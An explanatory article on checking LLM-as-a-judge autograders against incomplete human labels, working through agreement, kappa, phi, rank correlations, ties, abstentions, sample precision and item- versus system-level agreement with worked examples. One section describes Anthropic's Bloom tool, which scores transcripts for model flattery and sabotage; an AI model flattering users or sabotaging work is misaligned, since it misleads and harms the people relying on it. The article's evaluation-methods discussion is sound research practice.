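# Checking automated judges of model output against incomplete human labels

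## How an automated judge is checked against people

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores or labels another model's output. It may decide whether an answer is correct, whether a summary contains an invented fact, or which of two drafts is better. Practitioners call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the program an autograder. They trust a judge to the extent that its labels agree with human reference labels for the same outputs. But human annotators sometimes miss real flaws. When the judge marks one of these, the comparison counts it as the judge's error, so a judge's measured quality depends partly on how complete the human labels are.

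### Why people use automated judges

Some outputs don't need this kind of judge because a simple program can compare a one-word answer with the right one or run tests on code. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Free text is harder to check. Researchers have long scored it with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. As Li, Li and colleagues point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), these formulas measure similar wording rather than medical correctness. A summary can share nearly every word with the reference and still give the wrong dose.

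A human reader can catch the wrong dose, but slowly. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish checked 500 sentences from a language dataset. Each took six hours, and they agreed on 414 of the sentences. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested five language models as judges on four sets of expert-graded answers. In several cases, a judge with a single scoring guide matched or beat nonexpert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Dev and colleagues still treat expert graders as the standard.

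Use of LLM judges has grown quickly. Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies that used them: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### The validation procedure

Automated labels are of little use if they are wrong, so evaluators compare a judge with people before they rely on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from a network of government AI institutes, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Usually, people label a sample of outputs, the judge labels the same items, and evaluators compare the two sets of labels. If they match well enough, the judge labels the remaining outputs alone.

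Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) went through all of these steps in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. To study how chatbots react when a user disputes an answer, they collected 32,340 responses from 14 models. At the pace of the Luxembourgish annotators, one person would need almost 390 hours to read them. Their judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, which they asked four questions about each response, including whether the chatbot kept its original claim.

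Alnasser and colleagues drew a random sample of 320 responses, ensuring that it covered every model, topic and type of challenge. By contrast, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice of having experts rate a convenience sample, meaning whichever items are easiest to get. A judge may do well on those and badly on the rest. Some evaluators take equal numbers of items that the judge passed and failed, as in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). This gives annotators enough cases of the rarer verdict but changes the proportions, so evaluators have to reweight the counts to match the full set before describing it.

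A human expert labelled the 320 responses using the written guidelines included in the judge's instructions. A second expert then labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. This blinding matters because an annotator who sees the judge's verdict may go along with it.

Where several people label an item, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their answers, and the rules differ a good deal:

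- In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers, and a third helped to settle disagreements by majority vote.
- In *Tiny Moves* (2026), an error counted as present only if both annotators had flagged it independently. Under that rule, a flaw that either person overlooks drops out of the reference labels.

A judge's agreement rate can change a lot depending on whether it has to match at least one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

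The judge labels the same items as the people. Developers usually adjust a judge's instructions until its labels resemble the human ones, and the items they use for this are a poor test of the judge afterwards. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned the instructions on 540 hand-labelled items with one judge, DeepSeek, and kept 108 others aside. DeepSeek's agreement coefficient (a measure of how closely two sets of labels match, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.555 on the tuning items to 0.350 on the new ones. Another judge, Kimi, scored 0.712 and 0.711 with the same instructions, and the researchers chose it.

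The usual procedure is to compare the judge's labels with human labels, then use the judge's labels alone for the results. Alnasser and colleagues found that the judge and expert gave the same label in 82.2% of cases, while the two experts agreed with each other in 77.5% of a smaller sample. The published results come from the judge's labels on all 32,340 responses, including the finding that chatbots kept their original claim 65% of the time. On that question, the judge had matched the expert in only 70.9% of cases, mostly because they differed on whether a claim had been softened or kept. The 65% figure is therefore less secure than the overall agreement would suggest. Kim objects that the usual procedure uses the human ratings to justify the judge but leaves them out of the final estimate.

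### The two-by-two table

A single percentage of agreement hides the kind of mistake a judge makes. For yes-or-no labels, a table with four cells keeps that information. Suppose a judge and an annotator each check 200 summaries for factual errors, with these invented results:

| | Annotator: flaw | Annotator: no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: flaw** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Judge: no flaw** | 10 | 140 | 150 |
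| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Judge and annotator agree on 30 + 140 = 170 summaries, or 85%. Assume for the moment that the annotator is always right. The other measures then follow:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real flaws that the judge marks: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- **Specificity** is the share of flawless items that the judge leaves unmarked: 140 of 160, or 87.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of marked items that really are flawed: 30 of 50, or 60%.
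- A **false alarm** is a flaw marked where there is none. The judge has 20 of them.

These are all apparent scores, because they are measured against the annotator's labels. The judge's true scores, measured against what the summaries actually contain, may be higher or lower.

A judge that never marked anything would agree with this annotator on 160 of the 200 summaries, or 80%, but its sensitivity would be zero. Something similar happens in practice when flaws are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports on LLM judges that checked test items for a grammar benchmark. The judges were supposed to catch one class of items, which made up 5.5% of the total. They agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of all items, slightly more than a panel of five people did, but caught 9 to 20% of the items in that class, while a single human caught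 47%.

A judge can also err by reporting too much. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge and a blinded annotator looked for sensitive diagnoses in 300 generated texts. The judge reported a diagnosis in 51 of them. The annotator disagreed on 19 of those 51 and found no diagnosis that the judge had missed. Measured against this annotator, the judge's sensitivity is 100% but its precision is only 63%. Most of the false alarms (15 of 19) came from texts where the judge had only symptoms to go on. A developer can see what to fix from this breakdown, but not from the overall agreement of 85%.

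Plain agreement, Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance) and the usual correlations keep the same value if judge and annotator swap places in the two-by-two table of their labels. They therefore cannot distinguish a strict judge, which marks too much, from a lenient one, which marks too little. For this reason, *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends that researchers publish the table's four counts, or at least precision and recall.

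The reading of such tables depends on which outcome counts as "positive", which here is always a flaw. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, instead counts a correct answer as positive, so the 10.8% of answers that the judge rejected and people accepted are false negatives there but false alarms here. Under either definition, the judge was stricter than people, since only 0.9% of all answers were ones that it accepted and people rejected.

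### The kinds of label

The table above fits a judge that answers yes or no, the simplest case. A judge may instead state a **preference** between two outputs. Dev and colleagues note that this setting is well studied but has limited use when there is no second output, or when one wants to know how good an answer is. Comparisons can also end in ties, and the evaluator must say whether a tie counts as a disagreement, half of one, or none.

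Other judges give a **score on a scale**. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had a judge rate answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and technicality, and compared its scores on 198 answers with the average of three human ratings. The judge agreed with this average more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers think this is probably because averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the result does not show that the judge is a better rater than a person. Evaluators use correlations or weighted coefficients for these scores because a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

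A judge can also **mark a span of text**, such as the words "twice daily" in a summary of a prescription that reads "once daily". The judge and the annotator will often highlight slightly different words, so the evaluator needs a rule for when two marks refer to the same flaw. The evaluator also can't count the flawless stretches that both left unmarked, which belong in the bottom right cell of the table, because a text can be divided into stretches in any number of ways. Precision and sensitivity don't use that count, but specificity does, so it has no obvious meaning unless the evaluator first cuts the text into fixed units such as sentences.

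Many judges are also allowed to answer that they cannot tell. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of 100 judgements in which both sides sometimes abstain. Agreement is 71% if the evaluator drops the abstentions, 70% if they count as "no", and 60% if they count as a separate category.

### Three causes of a disagreement

Take the judge that checks medical summaries again. A disagreement with the annotator can arise in three ways.

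- **The judge is wrong.** It marks "no known allergies" as invented, although the phrase stands on the last page of the patient's record.
- **The annotator is wrong.** She reads past a changed dose that the judge has marked, which is an omission, or she misreads the record and marks a correct date, which is a false alarm.
- **The item has no single right label.** The summary leaves out a minor childhood illness, and competent doctors differ on whether that is a flaw.

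All three are counted in the same cells. The 20 summaries that only the judge marked in the invented example may include false alarms by the judge, omissions by the annotator, and cases open to argument. The counts alone don't distinguish them.

A second annotator helps somewhat, because the judge is more likely to be wrong when it differs from two people who independently agree. Both people may still have overlooked the same thing. Alnasser and colleagues compared the judge with the labels on which both experts agreed. It matched 84 to 96% of these labels on three of the four questions, but only 44.9% on the fourth, which asked whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. The disagreements on that question seem to be largely the judge's errors.

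Other disagreements are harder to attribute to an error by the judge or the annotator. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a judge with an annotator on 521 fields of bibliography entries. They differed on 102, and in 44 of these the annotator saw a partial match while the judge chose a harsher label. Some of the disagreement was over the entry type. The judge treated every mismatch alike, while the annotator followed a guideline that related types match in part. Both labels are defensible to the extent that people can disagree about which types are related, though one could also call the judge's label an error. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is good advice where it can work, but it leaves out much of what people now ask judges to assess, such as empathy or helpfulness.

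The usual calculations count every disagreement between the judge and the human labels as the judge's error. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their recommendations assume reliable human labels, and that this assumption is doubtful for subjective tasks. Kim makes the same assumption and calls it "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact".

### Earlier cases in translation and retrieval

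Machine translation and document retrieval faced this question before language models could grade anything. Researchers in machine translation have compared automatic metrics with human ratings since the early 2000s, and they had to ask how far they could trust the ratings themselves. In document retrieval, the problem was missing labels. TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 1992, used collections too large for anyone to read in full. Assessors read the documents that the competing systems had ranked near the top, and the scoring treated every unread document as irrelevant, so a later system got no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody had read.

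## What the agreement and correlation figures compute

An evaluator with two columns of labels, one from the judge and one from people, usually reduces them to one or two numbers. As *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes it, many researchers treat the model as one more annotator and calculate how often it matches the human ones. The simplest figure is **percent agreement**:

agreement = (items that both labelled the same) / (all items)

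The survey lists Cohen's kappa and Spearman's correlation as common additional measures, and many papers also report Pearson's correlation, Kendall's tau or Krippendorff's alpha. These statistics measure different things, so the same labels can score poorly on one and very well on another.

### One small set of scores

Suppose a person and a judge each score five summaries for quality, from 1 to 5:

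| Summary | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Judge** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They give the same score to B and E, so agreement is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

**Pearson's r** measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the person's scores, y for the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

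The means here are 3 and 3.2. The products in the numerator add up to 7, and the squared distances to 10 for the person and 6.8 for the judge, so r = 7/√68 = 0.85. A value of 1 means all points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

**Spearman's rho** is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. The judge's two lowest scores are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 and 2, and the judge's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 3 and 5. The person's ranks are 1 to 5, so rho is 0.87.

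**Kendall's tau-b** compares the summaries two at a time. A pair is concordant if person and judge put the same summary ahead, and discordant if they put opposite ones ahead:

τ_b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √[(pairs the person did not tie) × (pairs the judge did not tie)]

Five summaries make ten pairs. Eight are concordant, one is discordant (C and D), and the judge tied A with B. So τ_b = (8 − 1)/√(10 × 9) = 0.74. Kendall's figure is often lower than Spearman's on the same data, so a paper that reports only Kendall can look weaker than one that reports only Spearman, even if the judges match the human labels equally well. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that write research reports, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10. The benchmark's automatic scores correlated with the experts' mean ratings at 0.78 to 0.83 by Spearman and at 0.70 to 0.75 by Kendall.

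**Cohen's kappa** starts from percent agreement and corrects it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the person and the judge each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. p_e is the sum, over all labels, of the fraction of items the person gave that label times the fraction the judge gave it. In the example p_e is 0.2, so κ = (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.25. This is low because plain kappa, like percent agreement, counts every near miss as a full disagreement. **Weighted kappa** weights each disagreement by its size, usually the squared gap between the two scores. In the example the average squared gap is 0.6 and the average expected by chance is 3.4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/3.4 = 0.82.

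**Krippendorff's alpha** has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels from the pool of all labels. With squared gaps, D_o is again 0.6 and D_e is 3.76, so alpha is 0.84. Researchers like alpha because it works with any number of raters, with several kinds of scale, and when raters have skipped some items. But it doesn't account for flaws that raters overlook. If an annotator reads a summary and misses the flaw, the data records "no flaw", and alpha treats it like any other label.

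The same ten scores have produced seven different figures, ranging from 0.25 to 0.87, so it makes sense to choose a coefficient that suits the scale. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models clarify problems in computational science, uses kappa for yes-or-no labels, weighted kappa for ordered grades, and both Spearman and the average size of the error for continuous scores.

### Five coefficients that become one on yes-or-no labels

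With yes-or-no labels, most of this variety disappears. Let *a* be the number of items that both sides mark as flawed, *b* the number that only the judge marks, *c* the number that only the annotator marks, and *d* the number that neither marks. The **phi coefficient** is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The earlier two-by-two table of 200 summaries has *a* = 30, *b* = 20, *c* = 10 and *d* = 140, so φ = (4,200 − 200)/√(50 × 150 × 40 × 160) = 0.577.

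Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient all equal phi here. The result is old, but they think people who validate judges easily overlook it.

- **Pearson and Matthews.** If one writes 1 for "flaw" and 0 for "no flaw", Pearson's formula simplifies to the phi formula. The Matthews coefficient is the same formula under another name.
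- **Spearman.** Yes-or-no labels have only two ranks. The 160 summaries that the annotator left unmarked share the average rank 80.5, and the 40 marked ones share 180.5. Replacing 0 and 1 with these ranks only shifts and stretches the scale, which leaves Pearson's r unchanged.
- **Kendall.** A concordant pair joins a summary that both marked with one that neither marked, which makes 30 × 140 = 4,200 pairs. A discordant pair joins a summary that only the judge marked with one that only the annotator marked, which makes 20 × 10 = 200. The annotator's labels differ in 40 × 160 pairs and the judge's in 50 × 150. With these numbers, the formula for tau-b is 4,000/√(6,400 × 7,500), or 0.577 again.

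This holds as long as each side uses both labels at least once. A paper that reports three correlations of 0.58 for yes-or-no labels therefore provides only one piece of evidence.

Almost the same applies to panels of several judges. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, differs from alpha on yes-or-no labels only by a small correction for sample size. With three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001.

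Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 recent papers on LLM judges and evaluators. By their coding, eleven mainly concern graded scores, seven concern comparisons between outputs, three concern yes-or-no labels, two concern panels of judges, and one covers several kinds of label. The papers broadly match their metrics to the kind of label, but they treat ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways and almost never present this as a deliberate choice.

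The audit supports the complaint about unstated choices better than the complaint about duplicate coefficients. The papers that report Pearson, Spearman and Kendall together mostly do so for graded scores, where the three can differ. The audit's table lists no paper that reports several of them for raw yes-or-no labels. The equivalence is still a useful warning, particularly for anyone who grades answers against a checklist, but the audit doesn't show that the error is common.

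### What kappa adds

Kappa is close to phi without being identical to it. On the 200 summaries, the judge marks 25% and the annotator 20%, so p_e = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.571, against a phi of 0.577. Written with the four counts, kappa is:

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)]

Kappa's numerator is twice phi's, so doubling both the numerator and denominator of phi gives the two fractions the same numerator. Kappa's denominator is the sum of two products, and phi's is now twice the square root of those two products multiplied together. A sum of two positive numbers is never smaller than twice the square root of their product, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. If phi isn't zero, the two are equal only when the judge and annotator mark the same number of items.

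The gap between phi and kappa is small in this example because the marking rates, 25% and 20%, are close. If the annotator instead marks 10 of 100 summaries and the judge marks the same 10 and 30 more, agreement is 70%, phi is 0.41 and kappa is 0.29. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend kappa as the one coefficient that adds information to phi, because a gap between the two shows that the judge and annotator mark at different rates.

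A reader can sometimes work this out even when a paper does not print the counts. For one of its yes-or-no measures, *SCICONVBENCH* reports exact agreement of 71.2% and a kappa of 0.47. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance, p_e, gives about 0.46. With two labels, p_e falls below one half only if one side says yes to more than half of the items and the other to fewer than half. So the judge and the people must have differed noticeably in how often they said yes, though neither published figure shows this directly.

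### When flaws are rare

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described an oddity of kappa now called the kappa paradox. In each of two invented sets of 100 items, the judge and annotator agree on 90 and disagree on 10, with five disagreements in each direction.

| | Both "fine" | Both "flawed" | Only judge "flawed" | Only annotator "flawed" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
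| **Rare flaws** | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| **Common flaws** | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the first set, each side calls 95% of the items fine, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so κ = (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05. In the second set, the agreement expected by chance is only 0.5.

This may not be much of a paradox. In the first set, the judge and annotator marked ten items between them and agreed on none of them. That should worry an evaluator who wants the judge to find flaws, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show it. Kappa is equally useful for detecting a judge that never marks anything. In the earlier example, such a judge agreed with the annotator on 80% of the summaries, but its kappa is zero. Phi is undefined there because its formula would divide by zero.

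A better reason to distrust kappa is that it can change while the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real flaws and leaves 90% of flawless items unmarked, and is compared with an annotator who is always right. Agreement is 90% whatever share of the items is flawed, but kappa is 0.80 if half are flawed and 0.43 if 5% are. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, the first value is "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) and the second is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60).

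Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless flaws are about equally common in both. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge to check a model's reasoning against a list of criteria. On 664 of these yes-or-no checks, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, slightly less than in the invented sets, and kappa was 0.76. These two figures imply an expected agreement of about 55%, so "satisfied" and "not satisfied" must both have been fairly common.

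The problem also arises within a single study when the judge checks several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55. If one pools all the decisions first, they estimate a kappa of about 0.85, and the poor result on the hard criterion nearly vanishes. (Evaluators may also average scores over each system's outputs before they compare them, which measures something different again.)

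### Ties and abstentions

In comparisons between two outputs, the judge or the person may call a tie. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, they pick the same winner 60 times and opposite winners 15 times, and in the other 25 exactly one of them calls a tie. Agreement is 80% if the evaluator drops the ties, 72.5% if each counts as half an agreement, and 60% if each counts as a disagreement. The paper behind MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions for chatbots, reports agreement both with and without ties, so readers can see how ties affect the figure.

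Abstentions raise the same difficulty. In Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier example of 100 judgements, the way the evaluator handles abstentions affects both agreement and kappa. Kappa is 0.42 if the evaluator drops them, 0.39 if they count as "no", and 0.37 if they form a separate category. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that each treatment measures something different, so the choice is more than a matter of data cleaning.

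**Dropping abstentions** measures the judge only on items where neither the judge nor the human abstained, 70 of the 100 here. The result equals its performance on all the items only if abstaining is unrelated to how the item would have turned out. This is often doubtful, since people and judges are likely to abstain on the hard cases. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that evaluators who report accuracy on the remaining items also report what share of all items they make up.

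**Counting an abstention as "no"** keeps all 100 items, but a judge that abstains on whether a dose is wrong then gets the same score as one that marks the dose correct. The difference can matter because a hospital could send a summary to a doctor when the judge abstains, but would have no reason to do so when the judge marks the dose correct.

**Keeping abstentions as a third category** preserves the information, but the evaluator must then decide how far "cannot tell" lies from "yes" and "no". Fleiss' kappa treats all three labels as equally far apart. Krippendorff's alpha puts "cannot tell" in the middle if the evaluator specifies that the labels are ordered. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the two statistics can then rank the same judges differently. With a third value, the five correlations are also no longer all equal. If "cannot tell" is coded as one half, Spearman generally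 differs from Pearson.

The best treatment depends on how the evaluator will use the labels. In *DRBench Pro*, the judge can return three verdicts on whether a report covers a point. *DRBench Pro* validates the judge by counting "satisfied" as covered and the other two verdicts as not covered, for both the human labels and the judge's. It scores the final benchmark the same way, so the measured agreement applies to the labels used in scoring.

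### A judge that scores everyone too high

Correlations, too, miss some errors, such as a judge scoring every item one point too high. Suppose a person gives four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all exactly 1, but agreement is 0% because the judge never gives the same score as the person, and kappa is −0.23. Weighted kappa and alpha, which account for the size of the gap, are both about 0.71.

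This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which summary is best, but one who reports how many summaries score 4 or more will count two where the person would count one. Calculating the average difference between the judge's scores and the person's, which is +1 here, would reveal the problem.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, designed a test to address this weakness. They had 54 language models score 1,994 answers to questions against reference answers. Three trained annotators had scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first step, a judge had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human scores, and 36 of the 54 did.

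In the second step, Han and colleagues computed each judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three results. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. They converted each judge's kappa into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from this human average. To reach the top tier, a judge could be no more than one standard deviation below the average. Of the 36 judges, 27 reached it, including four that were more than one standard deviation above the average. Han and colleagues leave open whether those four are more reliable than a single annotator or merely ignore fine distinctions. GPT-4o passed the first step with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

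They conclude that correlation alone is not enough to choose a judge. This is right as a matter of arithmetic, but their results are weak evidence for it. The 27 judges that passed are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations. The lowest correlation among them was 0.826, and the highest among the nine that failed was 0.823. The second step therefore worked mostly as a stricter pass mark, since a cut-off of 0.825 in the first step would have chosen the same judges without any kappas. The two steps also use different human standards. Correlation compares a judge with the average of three people's scores, while kappa compares it with one person's. The average is easier to match because it is less noisy, and noise in the labels limits how well any judge can match them.

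The pass mark is rather unstable because the standard deviation in the z-score is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753. The paper's text reports kappas between 0.781 and 0.816 for the judges in the human range, but its results table includes several below 0.77.

Comparing an agreement coefficient with a rank correlation can still help to diagnose a disagreement. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models judge the same 200 samples for each measure and computed both alpha and Spearman. On one measure, alpha was only 0.42 and Spearman was nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better. If they had differed only in strictness, their rankings would still have matched and Spearman would have been much higher. This test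 compared the judges only with each other, so high agreement would not have shown that they agree with people.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate these problems more formally. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to estimate the quality of each output separately from how a judge uses the scale. They first check that the judge's scoring stays stable when they add typos, line breaks or synonyms to its instructions, and then compare the judge with people. They consider a judge too lenient or too strict if it separates good outputs from bad ones about as widely as people do but its quality estimates as a whole are far from theirs. A single correlation can't show whether a judge is too lenient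 or too strict in this way, or whether its scores would change with a slightly different prompt.

### What 40 transcripts can establish

Even a suitable coefficient is only an estimate, often from a small sample of human labels. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that tests models for unwanted behaviour such as flattery or sabotage. One model invents scenarios and acts them out with the model under test, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

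To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had several models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

One can work out roughly how precise the 0.86 is. Correlations near 1 have lopsided errors, so statisticians first convert them to a scale where the errors are more even:

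z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.293 and the standard error is 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. (The formula is for Pearson's r, and a common adjustment for ranks widens the interval slightly, to about 0.72 to 0.93.) For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives about 0.57 to 0.86. The two intervals overlap a good deal, but because both models scored the same transcripts, a proper test of the difference would need the individual scores.

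The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 40 transcripts were not a random sample. Gupta and colleagues chose them from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because extreme cases are easy to rank. The correlation would probably be lower in a test where most transcripts score 1 or 2. They also acknowledge refining the judge's instructions by looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the models.

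Bloom's headline result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and Spearman correlation doesn't test that cut-off. A judge that always scored two points too high would still rank the transcripts perfectly, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to at least 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, they found no systematic error. Those transcripts were very technical or showed behaviour that could be read either way. For a tool that counts severe cases, this comparison is more relevant evidence than the Spearman correlation of 0.86.

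A larger set of labels can also be less informative than its size suggests. The 664 checks in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* came from only 100 responses, and a judge that misreads a response may get several checks wrong at once. If all 664 were independent, the agreement of 89.3% would have a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. If the judge agreed with the human labels on either all or none of the checks for each response, the margin would be about 6 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating it by resampling whole responses instead of single checks.

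Human labels are expensive, but a coefficient computed from a few randomly chosen items can be far from the true value. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose a better small sample. Several other language models first score all the items, which is cheap. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets and four coefficients, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. The method depends on the other models being a reasonable guide to where people would agree with the judge, and it doesn't correct mistakes in the human labels.

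### Exchanging judge and annotator

Swapping the judge's labels with the human labels doesn't change percent agreement, kappa, alpha or the correlations. Percent agreement counts matches, which are the same from either side. Phi and kappa contain *b* and *c*, the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, and swapping them changes neither result. Pearson's formula multiplies the two scores for each item, so their order doesn't matter, and alpha pools everyone's labels.

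In the earlier example of 100 summaries, the annotator marks 10 and the judge marks the same 10 and 30 more. Agreement is 70%, phi is 0.41 and kappa is 0.29. If the annotator instead marks 40 and the judge marks only 10 of those, all three figures stay the same, although the first judge marks four times as many summaries as the annotator and the second marks a quarter as many.

Sensitivity and precision do distinguish these judges, since the first has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 25%, and the second has the reverse. But they do so only because the evaluator assumes the human labels are correct. If the first judge's 30 extra marks are false alarms, its precision really is 25%. If they are flaws the annotator overlooked, the judge made no mistakes and the annotator's sensitivity is 25%. The labels are the same in both cases, so no formula applied to them can show which is true,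 and someone has to look at the 30 summaries again.

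## Agreement on single outputs and agreement on rankings

Many evaluators care less about the 30 disputed summaries than about which system writes better ones. They average each system's scores and compare the averages. A judge's agreement with people can be measured on single outputs (the **item level**) or on these averages (the **system level**). With the same labels, the correlation can be very low at the item level and very high at the system level.

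### Why averaging raises the correlation

Suppose a judge and a person both score summaries from many systems. For simplicity, all summaries from one system are equally good, and quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the person's. If both average their scores over n summaries per system, the expected Pearson correlation is:

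r = (variance between systems) / (variance between systems + error variance / n)

For single summaries, r = 0.09/(0.09 + 1) = 0.08. For averages over 100 summaries, r = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90. Averaging raises r without making the judge or the person more accurate, because it cancels most of their errors and keeps the differences between systems.

Averaging reduces only the errors that are unrelated to the system. Suppose the judge also scores all summaries from some systems too high because of their style, and all summaries from others too low, and these errors again have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across systems. The scores for a system's summaries then all contain the same error, so averaging doesn't remove it. The correlation can't rise much above 0.71, however many summaries the evaluator adds.

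*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes such a case from the 2024 contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. One system, TOWER-V2-MBR, used the automatic metric COMET to choose among its own candidate translations. Automatic metrics ranked the system first in every language pair, but people did not. Choosing translations by one metric probably also exploits the weaknesses of similar metrics, and a larger test set wouldn't have fixed the disagreement.

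### Few systems, or one very bad one

A system-level correlation has only one data point per system. With three systems, a judge that ranks them at random gets the order right one time in six. In the WMT data used in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), each language pair has 557 to 1,976 text segments but only 12 to 26 translation systems.

A single very bad system can also produce a high correlation. Here are invented average scores for five systems:

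| System | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 40 |
| **Judge** | 82 | 80 | 83 | 81 | 40 |

On the four good systems, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly zero. Adding E raises Pearson to 0.996 and Spearman to 0.5. These higher correlations show that the judge can separate a terrible system from good ones, but they are little help to a developer choosing between A and D.

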